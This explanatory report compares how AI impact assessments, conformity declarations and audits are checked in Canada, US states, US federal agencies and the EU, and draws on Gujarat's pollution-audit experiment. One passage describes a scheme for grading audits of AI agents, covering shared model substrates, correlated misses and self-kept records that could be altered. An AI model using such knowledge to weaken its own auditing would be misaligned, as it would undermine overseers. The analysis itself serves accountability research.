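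The review was therefore useful mainly as a check on management. It led to clearer responsibilities and a better monitoring plan, but the claim about accuracy still depended on the department's documents.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out a more technical review of IRCC's system for sorting visitor visa applications. It examined how the developers had divided their data into training and test sets and how they had handled refusals, which were a small share of the cases. Das and colleagues report that the council also recommended trying more complex kinds of model. IRCC kept its simpler decision trees because they were easier to explain.

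That review dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover all of the directive's requirements. The reviewers endorsed retraining the models every three months. If IRCC kept to that schedule, it had retrained them at least a dozen times by the time it published the assessment in January 2022, so the reviewed version was no longer in use.

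The form can also omit the harm that people notice most. The visa assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only sorts applications and makes favourable eligibility findings. Das and colleagues compared this with discussions on Reddit, where applicants said long waits had disrupted weddings, job offers and parents' visits around a birth. Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts they collected fell into the groups specific to these visas, and none can show that the sorting system caused a delay. The posts do suggest that departments should also measure waiting time.

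### Whether departments comply

Assessments were slow to appear under the directive. In early 2021, nearly two years after the directive took effect, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper's finding that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024. Nearly half of the published assessments concern IRCC, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, so the public record is weighted toward that department and doesn't represent the government as a whole.

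The number of assessments that should exist is harder to establish. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examined 409 systems in the federal register of AI, but the register and the directive cover different sets of systems. A translation tool might appear in the register without needing an assessment, while the work permit tool needed one even though it uses no AI. The gap between 22 assessments and 409 systems is therefore a reason to investigate compliance, but it doesn't show how many required assessments are missing.

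IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven assessed immigration systems, all at level 2, including one for privately sponsored refugees. That level may be correct, since several of the tools can only approve applications, but it also means that each system needed only one expert reviewer. The reviewer has often been another part of the federal government. For example, Shared Services Canada, the government's computing agency, reviewed the tool for visitors who want to extend their stay, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for that tool.

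### Colorado's repealed duty

Canada's directive binds federal departments, while Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in May 2024, would have extended impact assessments to private companies. The law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Deployers would have had to complete an assessment of each system every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to it.

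In the assessment, the deployer had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, inputs and outputs, and analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination. It also had to explain how it would inform consumers and monitor the system, and list "any metrics used" to evaluate performance. The Act did not prescribe a test or a minimum result. Developers had to give deployers documentation of how they had tested for performance and discrimination, so a deployer could have filled in the metrics by repeating the developer's figures.

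The Act did not require anyone independent to check the figures in an impact assessment. The deployer could write the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and had to keep it for at least three years after it last used the system. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public had no right to one. A deployer that followed the Act's requirements would also have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so an unchecked figure could have helped it defend itself.

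The legislature postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Act and removed the assessment duty before it took effect.

When Polis signed the original bill, he warned that it would create a complex compliance regime and objected that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. A month later he, the attorney general and the bill's Senate sponsor promised revisions, including a shift from advance disclosure to investigation after the fact. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws went further and suggested that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. That objection concerns liability for unequal outcomes and doesn't apply to a duty to record how a system performs, because recording performance doesn't force anyone to change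 the system's output.

Consumer and labour groups wanted to keep the protections because people who lose a job or a loan to an automated decision seldom know how it was made. This is a good argument against relying on investigation after the fact, which requires someone to notice a problem and the records to still exist. But the Colorado assessment was a weak means of verification because it did not provide an independent test. Its repeal deprived the attorney general of a dated record of claims to check.

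### California's risk assessments

California instead requires assessments under privacy law. Under California Privacy Protection Agency rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy act must assess certain risky uses of personal information, including in automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about employment, housing or lending.

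In the assessment, the business states why it wants to process the information, which categories it will use, how long it will keep them and how many people the processing will affect. It describes the expected benefits, the possible harm to consumers and its safeguards. For automated decisions, it must also explain the system's logic, including assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. The rules do not require an error rate or selection rates by group, so a business could complete the assessment of a CV-screening tool without an impact ratio.

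A business must finish the assessment before it begins the activity, review it at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities already under way when the rules took effect, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. By 1 April 2028 it must send the agency a summary of its assessments from 2026 and 2027, including the number completed and the kinds of activity and personal information involved. It must supply the full reports only if the agency or the attorney general demands them, and then within 30 days.

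A member of the executive management team who is responsible for the assessments must sign the submission under penalty of perjury. The signer attests that the business conducted the assessments and that the information it filed is true. This doesn't cover a performance figure in a report the business has not filed, so an executive could sign truthfully while relying on a supplier's selective result.

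The same rules treat cybersecurity more strictly. A business whose data processing poses a significant security risk must have an audit by a "qualified, objective, independent professional". The auditor may be an employee, but must be free of influence from the business and cannot have built or run the security program. The findings must rest mainly on specific evidence, such as documents, sampling and tests, rather than on management's assurances. The regulator set no equivalent standard for risk assessments, including those that cover automated decisions.

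### Federal agencies in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, comes closer to requiring a second test. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and complete an AI impact assessment.

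The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its capabilities, its cost, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes a schedule for reassessment and the results of an independent review. The reviewer works inside the agency but must not have been directly involved in developing the system. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk.

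The memorandum also covers suppliers that keep their software secret. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test the system another way, for example by sending it queries and observing the answers, which lets the agency produce its own results. It may also give the supplier test data and collect the results, in which case the supplier runs the test but the agency chooses the cases. Neither the Canadian peer review nor the Colorado and California assessments require a deployer to test a system in these ways.

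Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses but do not have to publish the assessments or the internal reviews. Outsiders can therefore learn that a benefits agency uses a high-impact system but not how the agency tested it, so compliance in 2026 is difficult to judge from public documents.

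### Testing, checking and publication compared

None of these regimes requires a check by someone the deployer neither employs nor selects. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires an outside auditor. The table compares each regime's minimum requirements, which a department or company may choose to exceed.

| Regime | Who runs the tests | Who checks them | What the checker must repeat | What the public can see |
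|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, level 1 | The department or its supplier | No outside reviewer | Nothing | The completed questionnaire |
| Canada, levels 2 and 3 | The department or its supplier | At least one expert whom the department selects | Nothing | The questionnaire, and the review or a summary |
| Canada, level 4 | The department or its supplier | At least two experts whom the department selects | Nothing | The questionnaire, and the reviews or a summary |
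| Colorado's 2024 Act, repealed before it took effect | The developer, and the deployer if it chose to | The attorney general, on demand | Nothing | A general statement about the deployer's systems, without the assessment |
| California risk assessments | The business or its supplier, if either tests at all | The privacy agency or attorney general, on demand | Nothing | No assessment |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | The agency, in some cases through the supplier | A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system | Nothing, although the agency's own test can expose a supplier's error | A yearly inventory of AI uses, without the assessments |

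## Declarations of conformity and audited risk reports in the European Union

Two European laws require companies to assess their own systems, with very different checks on the result. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the developer of a "high-risk" system must establish that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, usually without an outside assessor if the system helps decide matters such as jobs or loans. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms assess the risks of their services every year and pay an outside auditor to examine their compliance. Although the DSA is not mainly about decisions on individuals, it offers better evidence of how outside checks work in practice, because platforms have already published two rounds of audit reports, while the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027.

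### How a developer certifies its own system

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act for two reasons. It may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. Or it may be a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it.

The CV-screening tool falls under Annex III, so its developer, which the Act calls the "provider", would follow a procedure called internal control. This procedure consists of three checks that the developer performs on itself, listed in the legal text on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page.

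1. The developer verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. This is the set of written procedures by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. For the CV tool, it would cover matters such as who approves a test plan.
2. The developer examines its technical documentation, the file that describes how it built and tested the system, and judges whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
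3. The developer verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation.

The developer would consider the impact ratio of 0.8 in the second check, when it reads its own test report and decides whether the result is good enough. Annex VI does not require it to repeat the test. The third check could reveal that the file describes version 2.0 when the developer is about to sell version 2.1. It might not reveal that the developer tested the tool eight times and reported the best result, because the file could still match the development process.

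The developer then signs a declaration of conformity, which states that it is issued under the developer's "sole responsibility", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. By drawing up the declaration, the developer assumes responsibility for compliance, according to the legal reference site ai-act-law.eu. Like the signature on a Canadian assessment, the declaration makes the organisation that ran the tests responsible but adds no evidence about the system.

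### What a notified body adds

The AI Act's alternative to internal control is assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has recognised as competent and independent enough to check products against EU law. Most notified bodies are private, and the developer pays for the assessment.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. The developer applies to a notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another one. This makes it harder to apply to several bodies at once and choose the most lenient. The notified body assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, the body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests,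 as appropriate".

This is the closest these procedures come to compulsory verification of a self-reported result. For a tool like the CV screener, a notified body could recount the 200 decisions, ask how many other test sets the developer had tried, and run the software on new CVs. But the body must test the system only if it is dissatisfied. If it finds a well-written test report convincing, it can issue a certificate without running the system. It can access the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

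After issuing the certificate, the notified body also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. The developer must tell the body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. These duties address the problem of a developer testing one version and selling another. A developer under internal control must also monitor its system, but does not have to let a notified body check how it does so.

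Article 43 of the Act determines which procedure applies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* reproduces the original article, and the table includes the changes lawmakers made in 2026.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
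| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose developer has fully applied recognised technical standards | Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the developer chooses Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems in Annex III | Annex VII | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the law on that product, with parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body, though some product laws let manufacturers rely on standards instead | 2 August 2028 |

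A public regulator acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use a biometric system that needs an Annex VII assessment.

Most Annex III systems do not need outside assessment because, according to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the risks these systems pose. Lawmakers therefore limited the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend Annex VII to hiring tools and other Annex III systems. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work. The first question will be difficult to answer from the developers' own files, so the Commission will need evidence from complaints, inspections or outside tests.

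### The critique from Germany's accreditation body

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures that the Act borrows from other product laws and argues that lawmakers chose many of them without considering AI. Jacobs, Kuch and their two colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, but all four work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, which checks whether certifiers and testing laboratories are competent.

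One problem is that the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such an assessment, including some in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions and could cause a patient's death. The medical device rules do not require a notified body to assess this software, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to it either.

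Jacobs and colleagues also object to procedures that examine a product but not the company behind it. A single inspection may be enough for a lift door, but AI systems can change as they learn, and can be hard to predict even when they don't change. They therefore want an assessor to look at how the company handles unexpected behaviour, and to return while the system is in use. Internal control also fails this standard because it involves no outside assessor and only a one-time check of the quality management system.

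This is a serious problem for software that suppliers retrain. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The supplier of a CV-screening tool that keeps learning from new job applications might therefore rely on its first declaration for years.

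One of the article's warnings is already out of date. The Commission had proposed adding a check of the quality management system for AI in regulated products while removing the provisions on examining and testing the AI itself. In some product categories, a notified body could then have approved a company's procedures without examining its system. The final version, which became law in July 2026, within days of the article's publication, requires both the quality management check and an examination of the AI.

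DAkkS accredits the kind of organisation that would gain work if more systems needed outside assessment, so its staff have a professional interest in the question. But their argument about changing systems doesn't depend on that interest, and the exemption for custom-made medical devices is in the legislation.

### The deployer's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some deployers to write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use an Annex III system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A government department that buys the CV tool would have to write an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

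The deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It also explains how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The article does not require an error rate or selection rates by group.

Much of the evidence can come from the developer. The deployer identifies risks "taking into account the information given by the provider" and describes human oversight according to the developer's instructions. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. A department could therefore meet the duty without testing the tool.

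The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on the market, and sends it a completed questionnaire. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system. It also does not require the deployer to send the data behind the developer's results, so the authority could not check an impact ratio from the questionnaire alone.

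Gill-Pedro (2025) points out in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the developer has already done an analysis similar to the deployer's. As part of its risk management system, the developer must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and document them for the conformity assessment. If the deployer bases its own assessment on that analysis, the two documents will probably agree, but the deployer's adds little confirmation because it came from the developer's.

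The Commission's original proposal did not include the Article 27 assessment. The European Parliament wanted it for all deployers of high-risk systems, but negotiations with member states restricted it mainly to the public sector. Gill-Pedro still sees considerable potential in it. On his reading, the Act fully harmonises the developer's duties, so member states can add little to them, but it sets only a minimum for the deployer's assessment. A public authority may examine a system more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use it, and the developer cannot challenge that choice as a barrier to trade within the EU.

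If courts accept this argument, a department could refuse to buy the CV tool until it had tested the tool on its own past applicants. The questionnaire would then contain a result that the developer did not produce. Whether a department does this will depend on whether it has the money and skills to run the test and is willing to delay the purchase.

Utrecht University's Data School developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. In a pilot between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, the Data School and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology team, guided Dutch public bodies through the assessment for 15 of their algorithms. The university reports that participants were always pleasantly surprised by the process and its outcome.

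This suggests that officials find a guided discussion of rights worthwhile, which is useful to know before thousands of them have to fill in a questionnaire. But the Data School designed the assessment and helped run the pilot, so the result is close to a developer's evaluation of its own work. Participants' satisfaction also doesn't show whether the 15 algorithms performed as their developers had reported, because the pilot didn't test them.

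### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Because Article 27 is among the postponed rules, no deployer has to write a fundamental rights assessment until December 2027.

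The delay will last longer for many existing systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later sales of the same model. A supplier that sells the CV tool once in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

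Article 27 itself changes little. The list of who must write an assessment, its required contents and the duty to notify the authority all stay the same. Previously, a deployer that had written a data protection impact assessment had to complement it with the fundamental rights assessment. Now the deployer may copy relevant parts of the earlier document or refer to them, and the official questionnaire must allow this. The change saves deployers from answering the same question twice, but if a deployer gives only references, the authority may have to request the other document to understand the assessment.

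The European Commission's AI Office now supervises AI built into very large platforms and most AI systems built on their developer's own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw the task if the body performs it badly. The developer still pays but can no longer freely choose the assessor. Hiring tools remain under internal control, so this change will not bring them an outside assessment.

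After a system reaches the market, the AI Office can inspect the company's premises, order it to provide access to the system, appoint independent experts, and impose fines for misleading information. An investigator could use these powers to compare the developer's documentation with the real system, but most documentation may never be checked this way.

### How platforms assess and audit their risks

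The DSA's strictest rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must identify and assess the systemic risks of its service every year, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. It must consider how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect those risks. It must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds.

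Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that doubts about the completeness and reliability of platforms' own data had led to calls for ways to verify it. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) provides one. At least once a year, the platform must hire an independent auditor to assess whether it complies with the DSA. The auditor must be technically competent to examine algorithms, and the platform must give it all relevant data. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. The platform publishes the report and its response to any recommendations.

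The preamble to the 2026 amendments to the AI Act makes the DSA's risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems built into very large platforms. A weak audit could therefore leave the AI Office poorly informed about such a system, although the office can still investigate it separately.

### What the auditors concluded

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024. The reports totalled almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte, which wrote some of them. KPMG, another of the auditors, counted 18 of the 19 overall reports as adverse or qualified. Auditors issue a *qualified* report when they find compliance except in certain respects, and an *adverse* one when they find more fundamental failings.

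Auditors were much more generous about the risk assessments than about platforms' other duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35 for only one platform, the social network X. Auditors declined to give an opinion on the main risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Most of the remaining opinions were positive, with or without comments. A platform could receive a qualified report because of another failing, such as slow replies to users, even though its auditor approved of its risk assessment.

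The second round showed a similar pattern for duties that are easy to check. KPMG compared the reports of 21 platforms and two search engines and found that content moderation received the most negative opinions. The worst results were for the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how they could contest the decision. On this duty, 43% of reports contained a negative opinion and 19% a positive opinion with comments. An auditor can test it by checking the dates and contents of a sample of notices, but no comparable sample can show whether a platform has correctly identified its effects on public debate.

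Albert found that auditors dealt with this difficulty by checking procedures. They asked whether the platform had documented a risk assessment process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own assessment, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one.

Platforms also helped define the standards for their own audits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), based on a reading of most of the first reports, describes an agreement between the accounting firm EY and Meta, Facebook's owner. EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Meta would define ambiguous terms. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. Publishing such definitions is useful because outsiders can now dispute them, but an auditor who accepts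 them can confirm only that the platform meets its own standards.

The DSA also requires platforms to offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Campaign groups complained that on Facebook and Instagram this setting did not last. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention the problem. It had not decided what an effective choice would require, so it had no criterion for judging whether a setting that did not last was compliant.

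Auditors did run some tests. EY submitted or inspected a report of illegal content on Facebook and confirmed that the person reporting it received an acknowledgement. For YouTube, EY compared the recommendation system's code and documentation with the company's public description and found that the main parameters matched. This verified the company's claim, but the check was narrow. In the same report, EY declined to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. Recommendations can cause the harms covered by Article 34 even when the list of parameters is accurate.

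Holznagel wanted auditors to gather their own data, for example by sending a platform many reports of illegal content and measuring its response, as happened under an earlier German law. The detailed EU rules on audits require tests of algorithms only if the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after other checks. He argues that research, press coverage and whistleblowers already provide grounds for such doubt about recommendation systems. Auditors may also test more than the minimum.

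### Auditors' opinions and the Commission's findings

The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, so its findings can sometimes be used to check the auditors' work. If an auditor approved a platform's conduct and the Commission later found a breach of the same duty over the same period, the audit probably missed something. Few such comparisons are possible, because auditors often gave no opinion on duties the Commission was investigating.

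For Facebook alone, EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions, including the main ones on risk assessment. It reasoned that the Commission might have important contrary evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

An auditor who is reasonably concerned about missing evidence can still state a conclusion, describe the evidence behind it and warn that an investigation is under way, rather than stay silent. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that explicitly allows auditors to skip duties under investigation, and EY itself said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Skipping them also distorts the record by leaving out the duties most likely to have been breached. Even perfect agreement between auditors and the Commission on the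 rest would therefore be weak evidence of how well audits detect violations.

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, concluded that X had failed to comply with parts of Articles 34 and 35 even though the Commission was still investigating the company. The Commission had opened proceedings in December 2023, partly over X's risk management. FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommendation systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document, but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts online while limiting their reach. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, without considering that it might create risks of its own.

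The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the risk management rules, so the fine neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's findings on them. In its analysis of the second round, KPMG counted 15 Commission investigations. Five had produced preliminary findings and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. With so few outcomes, and with auditors silent on many of the disputed duties, nobody can calculate a meaningful rate of agreement between auditors and the Commission.

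X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, a member of the same industry group as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, for its second audit. The DSA allows a platform to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence. But BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so the second audit contained less information about X's risk management than the first.

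## What makes a verifier independent

An independent verifier is supposed to have no stake in the result. Whether that is true depends on several arrangements, and within a single audit some can support independence while others undermine it. X's two auditors were outside firms with no part in running the platform, but X chose and paid them, so either could lose a client by reporting bad news.

### Who controls what

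Suppose a government department wants an outsider to check the CV tool's impact ratio of 0.8. How freely the outsider can work depends on the answers to six questions.

- **Who selects the verifier?** A developer with a free choice can pick a lenient one.
- **Who pays?** A verifier who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften the findings.
- **Who sets the scope?** The developer might agree to a check of selection rates by sex but not by age or disability.
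- **Who controls access?** The developer might hand over only the data from its most favourable test.
- **Who may edit or withhold the report?** The developer could publish a flattering summary, or nothing.
- **Who can dismiss the verifier?** The developer could end a check that is going badly.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. If a regulator selects and pays the verifier but the developer supplies the data, an honest verifier may still confirm a result that the developer picked as the best of eight. If the verifier sees everything but needs the developer's permission to publish, the department may never learn what the verifier found.

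### Two grading schemes

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) treats independence as a spectrum. A reviewer's independence depends mainly on how far the company under review controls which systems the reviewer examines, what the reviewer may ask and what becomes public. It also depends on whether the reviewer wants a lasting relationship with that company or similar ones. Self-assessment has low independence, and a review by an outsider under contract usually has medium independence. People who can investigate and publish without such constraints, typically journalists, academics and advocacy groups, have high independence.

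Bogen does not treat high independence as best for every purpose, because the most independent reviewers usually have the least access. But a paid audit can become more independent without losing access. For example, the fee can be the same whatever the auditor finds, an outside forum can settle disputes over access, and the auditor can agree not to sell the company other services.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a more technical scheme for auditing AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. They use "substrate" to mean the technical components a system depends on.

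| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Evidence: who could have altered the records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The system itself, because the record is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Some components, such as tools or hosting | The operator or the AI provider, which keeps the logs |
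| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the record is signed and an outsider has witnessed it, but the provider could have invented it beforehand |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and a fixed rule does the most important checks | Only someone who can defeat secure hardware that proves which software ran |

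The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the developer's AI model to read the developer's account, because the model may share the developer's blind spots and the account may be false.

The substrate axis matters because a second opinion adds little if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. If the developer's test and the verifier's test each miss a fraction p of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When p is 10%, both tests miss 1% of faults if there is no correlation. If the correlation is perfect, both miss 10%, and the second test catches no faults that the first missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent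 votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both tests would miss about 5% of faults. A verifier who asks a language model which applicants are qualified should therefore avoid the model family the CV tool uses.

The evidence axis has a limit that matters for impact assessments, because a signed and witnessed record of one test can be genuine without providing any information about seven others. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to specify what population it covers and what it leaves out. They report this coverage separately from the grade, since a record's authenticity doesn't establish its completeness, or vice versa.

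Their scheme can rank an insider above an outsider. In their mathematical model, an internal team with different AI components and tamper-proof records catches and reports at least 52% of each type of fault that the system itself missed. An outside firm that uses the same model family as the system catches and reports only 9% for most types. The two researchers calculated these percentages from assumed values and warn against quoting them as detection rates for real systems. The ranking is still a useful argument against assuming that any outsider is better than any insider.

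The principal axis is less convincing. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a notified body under the EU's AI Act the top grade, but a developer normally chooses and pays its notified body, which fits their description of grade 2. The axis also leaves out who can edit the report, which Bogen's scheme includes. Ghanem and Al-Bander say a conventional audit is enough for a tool that only scores applications for a human to decide, so a department could use Bogen's questions about control and add the one about evidence.

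### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Unlike either scheme, a field experiment on factory pollution shows how much independence changes what auditors report. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. For the factories in the experiment, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in water and air, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, although the written rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

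*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Together with the regulator, the researchers tried a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the factories and changed four things for them:

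1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
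4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of those factories without warning, so the researchers could compare the two systems using the same independent measurements.

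| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit for airborne particles. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met this limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the 39% in the table suggests that some auditors were still adjusting their readings.

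Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from using better auditors. Many of these firms could clearly measure pollution correctly, and did so when they had an incentive to be honest.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement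 came from the worst polluters, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the reformed system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers expected the other changes to depend on each other. With a higher fee but no back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

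Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator's leadership approved random allocation, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and the changes took effect in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, also credits the experiment with the new rules.

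### How far the result carries over to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe the conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors. They cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, so the problem is not limited to Indian factories or weak regulators.

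Back-checks should be easier for software than for factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. If the developer keeps version 2.1 of the CV tool and the 200 CVs, a second verifier should get the same decisions, unless the tool has a random element. The checks need not cover every audit. If a regulator rechecks a random 20%, a verifier who falsifies two audits has a 36% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies five has a 67% chance.

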